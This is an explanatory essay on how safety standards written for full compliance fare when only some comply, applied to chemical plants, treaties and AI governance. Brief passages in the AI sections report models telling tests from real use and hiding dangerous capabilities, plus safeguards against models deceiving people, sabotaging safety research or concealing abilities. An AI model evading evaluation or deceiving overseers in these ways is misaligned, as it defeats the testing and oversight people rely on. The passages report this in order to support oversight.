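# Applying full-compliance safety standards where only some comply

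## Standards that assume everyone complies

A safety standard sets out the precautions that people must take in a dangerous activity. Chemical plants, airlines and drug makers work under such standards, and governments and companies have recently begun to write them for advanced artificial intelligence. People who draft a standard often consider what would happen if everyone it covers complied. Usually some will not, and the rule that seemed best under full compliance may then be a poor choice.

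Suppose ten chemical plants in one region store the same toxic gas. With no rule, each plant has about one serious leak per decade, so the region has about ten. The regional government considers requiring double-walled tanks and automatic valves, which would prevent nine leaks in ten. If all ten plants comply, the region has one leak per decade. But the equipment is expensive, and four plants ignore the rule. The six that comply raise their prices, so buyers move their orders to the other four, which now run their old tanks day and night and have three leaks each. The regional total is 12.6 per decade, more than with no rule. A milder rule requiring hand-operated valves and a weekly check would only have halved the leaks, but it is so cheap to follow that all ten plants would have complied, for a total of five.

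The expensive rule is a full-compliance standard, meaning that its drafters chose its content because it would give the best result if everyone followed it. The region got partial compliance, in which some of those covered follow only part of the rule or none of it. A rule's stringency, or how much it demands, is a separate matter. An agreement to share reports of near misses demands very little of the plants, but it is also a full-compliance standard if its drafters chose it assuming that even the worst-run plants would report.

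### Why Rawls began with strict compliance

The terms come from political philosophy, mostly from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), first published in 1971. Rawls looked for the principles that should govern a society's main institutions, assuming that everyone acts justly and does their part. He calls this assumption strict compliance, which is another name for full compliance. Partial compliance theory deals with injustice, and its topics include punishment, just war, civil disobedience and compensation. Rawls calls the part of the theory that assumes strict compliance and favourable conditions ideal theory, and the rest non-ideal theory.

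Rawls grants that the problems of partial compliance are the urgent ones that people meet every day. He starts with ideal theory because he thinks it provides the only basis for understanding them systematically. At that point he assumes this more than he argues for it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* collects several supporting reasons from the book. People who make an agreement need to be able to count on one another to keep it. A principle meant to hold for everyone must be one that everyone could act on at once. The ideal also gives reformers a goal and a measure of how far the present falls short. Safety regulators need such a measure too, since nobody can report that a plant is halfway to compliance without a description of full compliance.

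Simon Căbulea May's *Why Strict Compliance?* (2021) raises the obvious objection to assuming full compliance. Nobody should argue for a workplace safety regulation, for example, on the premise that everyone will obey it, so why argue for principles of justice that way? May replies that members of a truly cooperative scheme answer to one another, and each has the standing to demand that the others keep the rules. They need to know what fair cooperation among people who keep the rules would be before they can say what counts as cheating and how to respond to it. May contrasts this with a firm whose workers answer only to management. Most safety regulation resembles that firm, because the plants answer to the regulator. May's defence therefore fits a pact among companies better than a regulation, and the objection still holds for regulation.

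In any case these are reasons for working out the full-compliance rule first, and it does not follow that anyone should enact it unchanged. Rawls is frank about this. The parties who choose the principles do not have injustice or unfavourable conditions in mind, so the principles may no longer hold there. (Philosophers dispute how far an ideal can guide action at all.)

Strict compliance still involves enforcement. Rawls observes that even people who share a sense of justice may suspect that others are shirking and be tempted to shirk too, which is why it is hard to imagine a voluntary income tax succeeding. Penalties assure people that others will comply, though the authorities may never need to impose them. A drafter who assumes full compliance therefore also assumes a working enforcer, often without noticing.

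### The unable and the unwilling

*Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini, 2012) separates two assumptions of ideal theory. The first is that everyone does what justice requires of them. The second is that conditions are favourable, meaning that the society is developed enough, economically and socially, for justice to be achievable. Non-ideal theory drops one or both assumptions.

*First steps toward a nonideal theory of justice* (2014) quotes Rawls's definition of favourable conditions as those in which people could establish and exercise their basic liberties "provided the political will exists". A similar test is useful for distinguishing plant owners who are unwilling to follow a safety rule from those who are unable to. Owners are unwilling if deciding to comply would be enough, and unable if they would still lack the necessary money, skill or surrounding institutions.

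The philosopher A. John Simmons, whose list *First steps toward a nonideal theory of justice* reproduces, speaks of deliberate and unfortunate non-compliance, and finds both in individuals, in a society's institutions and in whole societies. (Rawls's "outlaw states" and "burdened societies" are the international pair.) Carried over to safety standards, the list looks like this:

| | Unable | Unwilling |
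|---|---|---|
| Operator | Cannot raise the money for new tanks | Has the money and prefers to keep it |
| Regulator | Has one inspector for ten plants | Has enough inspectors and tells them to look away |
| State | Has no laboratory or court that can handle a case | Declines to adopt the rule in order to attract plants |

Unwilling and unable owners need different remedies. A fine may persuade an unwilling owner to comply, but it leaves an unable one with even less money for tanks. A grant helps the unable owner but also gives money to the unwilling one, who could already pay. Rawls argues that justice forbids the law from imposing a duty to do what people cannot do, and that the law should treat impossibility as a defence, or at least as a mitigating circumstance. He allows exceptions where the danger is grave. If rival sects are arming for civil war, for example, a government might punish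 the possession of weapons regardless of intent, as the lesser of two evils. Similarly, an owner who cannot afford a safe tank for the gas may deserve no punishment, but the government may still have to close the plant.

It is not always clear whether a plant is unable or unwilling to comply. A plant that chose to skip maintenance for years may truly be unable to comply this year, and any plant that hopes for an exemption has a reason to claim it can't afford to comply.

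### What a standard takes for granted

Drafters seldom write their assumptions down. Five are common:

- A competent and independent regulator, whose staff understand the technology and whose budget and careers do not depend on the firms they supervise.
- Honest inspection. Inspectors turn up, look, and report what they find, even when the plant is paying them.
- Courts that work, so that a penalty survives appeal and somebody collects it before the plant has changed hands.
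- Rivals under the same rule, so that careful firms do not lose their orders to careless ones across the road or across a border.
- Facts that outsiders can verify. A valve is there or it is not.

Compliance is much harder to verify with AI than with valves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The CADE Project's summary of that report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, notes that developers also often keep key information to themselves.

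A reader can find such assumptions in a text by going through the nouns and verbs of one clause and asking who has to exist, what they have to be able to do, and what follows under the text if they do not exist or cannot do it. A good clause to try is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the makers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it promise that, besides testing a model themselves, they will have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it, unless it is no riskier than a model already found safe.

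Outside testing requires enough evaluators with time to do it. The drafters saw that there might not be enough and wrote an exception. A company may go ahead without an outside test if it searched early for an evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody. It must then count the missing test as added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

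The evaluator's independence is harder to secure. The company appoints the evaluator, and the clause's criteria for adequate qualification cover expertise, information security and confidentiality, but not who pays the evaluator, so the clause relies on the evaluator to inspect honestly.

The evaluators must also be able to test the model. The company has to give them access to it, along with information and time, and must not store or analyse their test runs without permission. The results have to reflect how the model behaves outside the test, and a neighbouring clause calls for methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers.

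The clause also needs a regulator, although it barely mentions one. Its exception is written with some care for companies that cannot find an evaluator, but a company that doesn't want one could also use it after a half-hearted search. Only a regulator with enough staff to examine the search would notice. In the EU, the Code depends on the Commission's AI Office, and on the law behind the Code, to deal with such companies. Small companies can also ask the office for help finding or equipping evaluators.

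### AI safety standards at present

Standards for AI safety come in several kinds, most of them voluntary or national. Many frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, according to Silicon Republic's *Global AI leaders agree to safety rules at Seoul summit*. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Codes of practice such as the EU's are also voluntary, but companies can use them to show that they comply with a binding law, in this case the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules cover any provider that places a general-purpose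 model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Technical standards spell out methods and procedures, and signatories of the EU Code may be able to rely on international standards where these overlap with the Code. Summit declarations are another kind. In the newest, the Paris call of November 2026, developers promised to open their models to qualified independent experts and to build in ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

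Rival companies are often not subject to the same rule. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that ten companies backed the Paris call, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, but the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Google and Meta did sign an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. That accord also provides for an independent outside auditor, but according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it carries no penalties and does not assign a federal agency to supervise compliance. Each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this as flexible. The companies do not have to publish the audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign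 White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris call, but he said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that it will never work without regulators to follow it up. One would expect this complaint about a full-compliance standard, since the drafters chose sensible content but left out the institutions it depends on.

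### Five options

Someone who must write, adopt or enforce a standard but doubts that everyone will follow it can do one or more of five things.

The authorities can keep the standard and try to increase compliance by hiring more inspectors, raising fines, and offering loans to plants that cannot afford to comply. They can lower the standard, as the region would if it accepted hand-operated valves. They can also phase it in, keeping the final requirement but giving some or all of those covered more time to meet it. The EU phased in enforcement of its rules for general-purpose AI models. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not begin enforcing them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Lowering a standard, delaying it, or granting exemptions is a concession when the authorities do it because they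 do not expect full compliance.

A fourth option is to make the standard conditional, so that each party's obligations depend on what the others do. The six careful plants might agree to buy the new tanks once eight plants have committed to doing so. Or the government can replace the standard with a rule that depends on fewer people doing their part. If all ten plants buy their gas from a single depot, the government could license sales there and would need one honest inspector at the depot instead of ten at the plants.

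The choice depends on facts that aren't in the text of a standard, such as whether buyers move their orders to plants that don't comply. In the invented region, the four defiant plants had three leaks each only because they took over their rivals' orders. If the buyers had stayed where they were, those four would have stayed at one leak each, and the total under the expensive rule would have been 4.6 per decade, slightly better than the five under the mild rule. A government that can stop the orders from moving, perhaps by making large buyers show where their supplies come from, could therefore keep the expensive rule even if those four plants never comply.

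## Finding out who complies and why others do not

In the invented region, four of the ten plants did not follow the rule on tanks, and the government has to find out why before it can respond sensibly. Some owners may be unable to comply and need a grant, while others may be unwilling and need a fine. Another owner may have built a concrete basin around an old tank, believing that this made it double-walled, and would need a clearer rule. Another may never have heard of the rule, in which case a letter would be cheaper than an inspector.

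An inspector cannot tell from an old tank which of these explanations is true. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (Cohen, 1998) describes how Brehm and Hamilton tried to separate ignorance from evasion among American factories that had failed to file a new report on toxic emissions. They assumed that a factory with other environmental permits probably knew about the report, and that one with earlier violations was more likely to be evading it. They found considerable evidence of ignorance and some evidence of evasion. These clues are crude, because a factory with earlier violations may just be badly run, but regulators already hold the records needed to use them.

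### Two accounts of why states break treaties

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about the same question, applied to states rather than factories. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states seldom set out to break a treaty, and that noncompliance more often results from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take.

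Their example of ambiguity is a trade dispute. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, lawyers in the Nixon administration therefore devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "volunteered" to sell less. The United States imposed no official quota, and whether it broke the agreement is debatable.

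Capacity matters most where a government has promised to change what other people do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions it must regulate power stations and drivers, which takes scientists, officials and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their consumption of ozone-depleting gases. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help.

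If this account is right, the remedies are mostly helping states comply, writing clearer treaties and providing ways to settle disputes. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also think a treaty can survive a good deal of non-compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit. They acknowledge that nobody can measure how well states keep their treaties in general, since there is no obvious way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their premise that states tend to comply is therefore an assumption, which they adopt because it helps people trying to improve compliance.

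Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, call this the managerial view and defend the importance of enforcement against it. They accept that states mostly comply and that punishment is rare, but they think this is because most treaties require little of states. They imagine a school board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She goes to concerts in her own district and in a rival district that made no cuts, hears few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break.

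The board member failed to measure how difficult the music was. For treaties, Downs and colleagues measure the "depth of cooperation", which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states, each with a tariff of 100 percent, agree to equal cuts. Each state would gain by cheating while the other kept its word, and as the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. The only deterrent is the other state's threat to raise its own tariff again for some time. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the model, but in general deeper agreements need heavier punishments, so states that are unwilling to punish will sign shallow agreements and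 keep them. A high rate of compliance with those agreements is poor evidence that the same states would keep a demanding one.

### Evidence that could separate them

Downs and colleagues found few treaties that had sharply changed states' behaviour without much threat of punishment. There should be many if enforcement matters little. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also gave the new World Trade Organization faster dispute panels and made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

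There are exceptions, such as the deep arms cuts that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on at the end of the Cold War with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount these cuts because the Soviet system was collapsing. That is reasonable, but discounting them shows how much the test depends on guesses about what would have happened without a treaty.

Another test is to look at who breaks the rules and what they gain by it. If incapacity is the main cause, breaches should be most common among poor and badly staffed parties, and should occur even where they bring no advantage. The failures to report under the Montreal Protocol fit that description, but breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s do not. The United States was allowed to convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and both weighed nearly 36,000. Japan's cruiser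 *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced. Both navies had the skill to weigh their ships, so incapacity does not explain the excess. In international fisheries, too, the main violators were often developed states that could have afforded to monitor their catches.

Both accounts can therefore be right about different clauses of the same agreement. Following a reporting clause takes skill and breaking it brings little reward, so incapacity is a plausible explanation for failures. Breaking a limit on warships or fish catches brings a large reward, so unwillingness is more plausible there. A regulator should ask why parties fail to comply with each clause and avoid labelling a whole country or company as unwilling.

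From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges exceeded the limit many times over. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied despite the cost. Supporters of the managerial view credit transparency, because an inspector in port can see a tank, whereas a discharge on the open sea may have no witnesses. But ports could also turn away or detain a ship that lacked the required certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Since inspection became easier and penalties became heavier at the same time, we cannot tell from this case which of them worked.

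A cleaner test would change one factor at a time, for example by giving technical help to a randomly chosen half of the non-compliers and nothing to the rest. Comparisons across many treaties are weaker evidence, but they tend to support enforcement. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* reports that Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties often failed to achieve their aims except in trade and finance, and that enforcement mechanisms were the main feature drafters could change to make treaties more effective.

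### The auditors of Gujarat

All of this reasoning requires accurate compliance figures, which often come from the parties themselves. Cohen notes that a 1979 American government study of 921 pollution sources thought to be complying found that only 200 were. States grade their own readiness for epidemics, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* reports that critics regularly challenge the grades as easy to manipulate.

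The usual way to find out who complies is to hire outside auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of how well this works. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

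The system's rules included sensible safeguards. The Board recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

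The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years the researchers and the Board put about half of them, chosen at random, under a different system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
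- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent of plants exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73 percent falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings in audit reports falsely showed compliance.

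The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest people.

Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system than at the comparison plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the Board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A regulator who tracked only the compliance rate would have concluded that the reform did almost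 nothing. However, a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured effect, which shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings.

The four changes were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed, though the pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began. The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether, and around 30 percent of plants filed no report in a given year under either system. Honest audits would probably have changed less under a regulator that never punished anyone, but the Board was willing to act on what it learned. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

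The Gujarat plants could pick their own auditors, as AI companies can pick their own testers under the EU's Code or auditors under the White House accord. The safeguards on auditors' qualifications did not prevent false reports in Gujarat.

### What AI companies have done with their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company received a point on a question only if its documents showed that it had taken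 the action described.

The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple signed only in July 2024 and so had less time than the others. Companies did worst on security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers scored companies using only the companies' own documents, so the scores measure what companies disclosed and are not rates of compliance. A company may guard its model weights well without publishing how, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some of the companies that scored zero on weights mostly do not develop models, so that commitment hardly applied to them. The scores may also overstate compliance, because a company can earn a point by describing a practice, and nobody has checked these descriptions with an equivalent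 of Gujarat's repeated readings. The scores do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already attacked its own models in 2023 could promise to do so without changing anything, which is the shallow cooperation that Downs and colleagues warned about. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and regular public reports on what each company did to meet them.

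The promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024 are even harder to score. Anyone can count published safety frameworks, but the promise to hold back a model that is too risky applies only once a company finds such a model, and the company sets the risk threshold and runs many of the tests itself. If it has never held a model back, its models may all have been safe enough, or it may have set the threshold too high or missed a danger.

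When the EU's Code appeared in July 2025, Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusing to sign a voluntary code is not a breach, so a count of breaches among signatories would leave out the companies that objected most. The Commission could not make an official finding against anyone in the Code's first year, because its enforcement powers came later.

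California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

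OpenAI rejected this reading, saying the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for a long time. According to Fortune, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. Chayes and Chayes list ambiguous wording among the reasons states fail to comply with treaties, but here the company that benefits from the looser reading also wrote the text. A law that binds companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague or modest ones.

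In May 2026, OpenAI published a document for SB 53 and the EU Code, separate from its older framework, which it said includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Separating the two may make its legal duties easier to check, but it may also make it harder for a regulator to hold the company to anything more. A coalition of state attorneys general also asserted in 2026 that OpenAI may have violated older consumer protection and data privacy statutes (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

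Public bodies have also left gaps that make compliance hard to check. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or public benefits, are supposed to certify them against technical standards. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, and Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies are now in effect defining compliance for themselves. It usefully proposes judging any rule by whether a regulator can assess a company against something other than the company's own choices. Outsiders sometimes cannot read the rules. According to the AI Now Institute, the White House discussed a voluntary review of new models with developers in 2026 but did not publish the terms, which only the participating companies know.

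### Sorting the parties

A regulator, or a company that wants to know which rivals it can rely on, can sort the parties in five steps, one clause at a time.

1. **Check the clause.** Give two informed people the same facts and ask each whether the party complied. If they disagree, the clause needs rewriting, and it is too early to call anyone unwilling.
2. **Check the conduct.** Take a random sample and have somebody the parties neither chose nor paid measure it without warning. Those who pass are able and willing, at least for now. Ask what they did before the standard existed, since a party that changed nothing has not shown how it would respond to a stricter rule.
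3. **Tell the ones who failed.** Some will not have known about the rule or will have misread it, and they should correct the problem quickly.
4. **Compare the rest with similar parties that comply.** A plant is probably unable to comply if others with its income and staff fail too, and if it fails even where it gains nothing. If its equals manage and it fails mainly where failure pays, it is probably unwilling.
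5. **Offer help with a deadline, then measure again.** An unable party should improve once it has the money or the skill. One that refuses suitable help, or takes it and carries on as before, belongs with the unwilling and should face a penalty.

Parties need to be sorted again over time, because they change and because some comply for reasons that may not last. Cohen cites survey evidence that small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimate the chance of an inspection. They may become less willing to comply once they learn the real chance. Cohen also describes schemes in which a firm that fails one inspection faces more frequent inspections or higher fines. These schemes suit firms that are unwilling to comply, but a firm that is unable to comply will only fail more often.

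Some results should make the regulator doubt how it has classified plants. If fines go up and a plant classed as unwilling goes bankrupt without buying a tank, it was probably unable to comply. If a grant pays for a new tank and the owner leaves it empty to save on running costs, the owner was unwilling. Readings that cluster just under the limit suggest that some plants classed as able and willing were misclassified, and that the regulator should check the auditors first. If many more plants say they cannot afford to comply soon after the government announces an exemption for poor ones, the regulator should check their accounts before believing them.

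## Predicting what a strict standard does when only some comply

A regulator that knows who fails to comply, and why, still has to predict how they would respond to a stricter or milder standard. In the invented region, the rule requiring double-walled tanks led to more leaks than having no rule, even though the six plants that obeyed it became safer. Economists have a general result about such cases and several models that help predict when they will arise.

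### The theorem of the second best

A perfectly competitive economy would, in theory, use its resources efficiently. But if a few markets cannot be made perfectly competitive, bringing the others as close to perfect competition as possible is not necessarily the best policy. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something rules out one of the conditions for the best outcome, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable" (quoted in Wiens 2019, *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*).

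In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) returns to an example from the original article, in which a small country makes one good and imports two others. Suppose it brews beer, which it does not tax, and imports wine and cider. Ideally it would have no tariffs, but for political reasons it has to keep a 20 percent tariff on wine. The best tariff on cider is then somewhere between zero and 20 percent. Abolishing the cider tariff would bring one more price into line with the ideal, but cheaper cider would also draw some drinkers away from wine, which they already buy too little of because of the wine tariff. If the country imported wine glasses instead of cider, the best policy would be to subsidise them, because cheap glasses encourage people to buy wine.

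The tank rule failed for a similar reason, since the cost of the safe tanks drove buyers to the plants without them.

The theorem has an important exception. Wiens explains that later economists found the remaining conditions stay correct only if the problem is separable, meaning roughly that changing one part of it does not alter the costs or benefits of changing another. If buyers stayed with their usual suppliers, the region's problem would be separable and every safe tank would be a pure gain. So before enforcing a strict rule on those willing to follow it, a regulator should find out how their compliance will change what the others do.

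Economists disagree about how far such effects usually spread. Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that a policy change significantly affects only a few other markets that are already distorted, so an analyst can keep track of them. Lipsey replies that almost every market is distorted in some way, and that only case-by-case evidence can show how few of them a policy affects. He knows of few, if any, cases where the affected markets have been shown to be separable from the rest. This is discouraging for analysis of a whole economy, but a safety regulator usually has a narrower problem. Lipsey thinks economic advice works best on narrow problems, such as cutting a harmful emission by a given amount at the lowest cost. A regulator could, for example, ask the customers of ten chemical plants what they would do if prices rose.

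In the theorem, "in general, no longer desirable" means only that we can't assume partial progress towards the ideal is an improvement, so the ideal standard may still be right in some cases. The blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* adds that the proof is about the rates at which we trade one thing off against another. If one of those rates is stuck at the wrong value, the others should usually change too, but the best outcome within reach may still resemble the ideal in many ways. The post also argues that if the things we ultimately value add up, and more of each is always better, we should still get as close to the ideal as we can on those things. The region's government should therefore still aim for as few leaks as possible, but stop assuming that each new tank will reduce them.

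Wiens thinks the theorem can also apply to ultimate aims. He imagines scoring a society by multiplying its freedom, equality and security together, so that a society with none of one scores zero, however much it has of the others. If a society scored this way cannot reach the ideal balance between two of these values, the ideal balance with the third may no longer be the right aim. The disagreement is about whether ultimate values add up or interact, which matters less for a regulator whose only aim is to prevent leaks.

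Some critics complained that the theorem could justify almost any crazy intervention. Lipsey answers that anyone who proposes departing from a method known to work well still needs a well-reasoned argument. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to lower a safety standard because others will break it should be able to explain how the strict version would do harm. The government could do this by pointing to the orders that moved.

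### When violators pay a flat penalty

Even if no customers move, a strict standard can reduce safety by leading firms to stop trying to meet it. W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument in 1979. According to *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones, 1989), they argued that an agency without the resources to make everyone comply should, in most circumstances, choose a less stringent standard than it would if it had them. Their model uses a lump-sum penalty, so a violator pays the same however far it falls short.

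Suppose, for example, that meeting a standard that demands safety level s costs a firm θs², where θ (theta) reflects how expensive safety is for that firm. Doubling the standard then quadruples the cost. The values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A violator expects to lose 0.25, perhaps because inspectors catch one violator in ten and fine it 2.5. A firm therefore complies if θs² is no more than 0.25. Otherwise it does nothing, since a partial effort would cost money without reducing the expected penalty.

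With the standard at 0.5, even the firm with the highest costs would spend only 0.25 on complying, so every firm complies. Total safety, counted as the average per firm, is 0.5. With the standard at 1, only firms whose θ is 0.25 or less comply. They make up a quarter of the industry and the rest do nothing, so total safety is 0.25, half of what the lower standard produces.

In this example, 0.5 is the best standard when the expected penalty is 0.25. Every firm would also comply with a lower standard, but they would be less safe. Under a higher standard, some firms would stop complying, and the safety lost from them would exceed the safety gained from the firms that still complied. To double the standard and keep every firm compliant, the regulator would have to quadruple the expected penalty to 1, through heavier fines, more inspections or both.

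The conclusion also depends on how costs differ between firms. Suppose half of the firms have a θ of 0.2 and the other half a θ of 1. With a standard of 0.5, all firms again comply and total safety is 0.5. With a standard of 1.1, the high-cost firms don't comply, but the low-cost firms do because compliance costs them 0.242, just under the penalty. Total safety rises to 0.55. A regulator may therefore do better with the strict standard if many firms could cheaply do much more, even though half the industry will ignore it.

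### When the penalty grows with the shortfall

Jones replied to Viscusi and Zeckhauser that their advice depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose that a firm in the first example expects to lose 0.5 for each unit by which it falls short of the standard. Partial efforts are now worthwhile. A firm will keep improving until it meets the standard or until the next small step would cost more than the penalty it saves, which happens when safety reaches 0.25 divided by θ. Under a standard of 1, a firm with a θ of 1 stops at 0.25, one with a θ of 0.5 stops at 0.5, and one with a θ of 0.25 meets the standard.

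With the standard at 0.5, half the firms comply fully and the others comply partly, for total safety of about 0.42. With the standard at 1, only a quarter comply fully, but total safety rises to about 0.60. The firms with the highest costs behave as before. All the gain comes from firms that could cheaply exceed 0.5 but previously had no reason to.

| Expected penalty | Standard | Firms that fully comply | Total safety | Safety of the worst firm |
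|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 0.25 | 0.5 | All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flat, 0.25 | 1 | A quarter | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 per unit of shortfall | 0.5 | Half | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 per unit of shortfall | 1 | A quarter | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Under the graduated penalty, the compliance rate halves while safety rises by about 40 percent. As in Gujarat, the compliance rate is a poor measure of how firms behave.

*Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998) gives the principle behind Jones's reply. Once a firm has decided to break a rule, how badly it breaks it depends on how fast the penalty grows as the breach gets worse, not on the size of the penalty. A driver who faces the same fine at any speed over the limit has no reason to slow down from 120 to 100.

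The table leaves out the stricter standard's cost to firms that can barely improve. They pay much more in penalties, but their conduct doesn't change. A firm with a θ of 1, for example, reaches a safety level of 0.25 in both cases, but its expected penalty triples from 0.125 to 0.375. Some of these firms may close. If the regulator thinks they are unable rather than unwilling to comply, it may want to spend some of the fines on helping them.

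A regulator has to know which kind of penalty its firms expect before relying on either result. Jones reviewed American law and found that policies varied. Given how inspections and penalties worked under the then-recent environmental statutes, agencies short of resources should have made their standards stricter. Arguedas (2008), in *To Comply or Not To Comply*, cites examples from the US Environmental Protection Agency in which the part of the penalty unrelated to the seriousness of the breach ranged from about 3 percent of the total to almost 84 percent. Firms under the same agency may therefore face nearly flat penalties in one case and steeply graduated ones in another.

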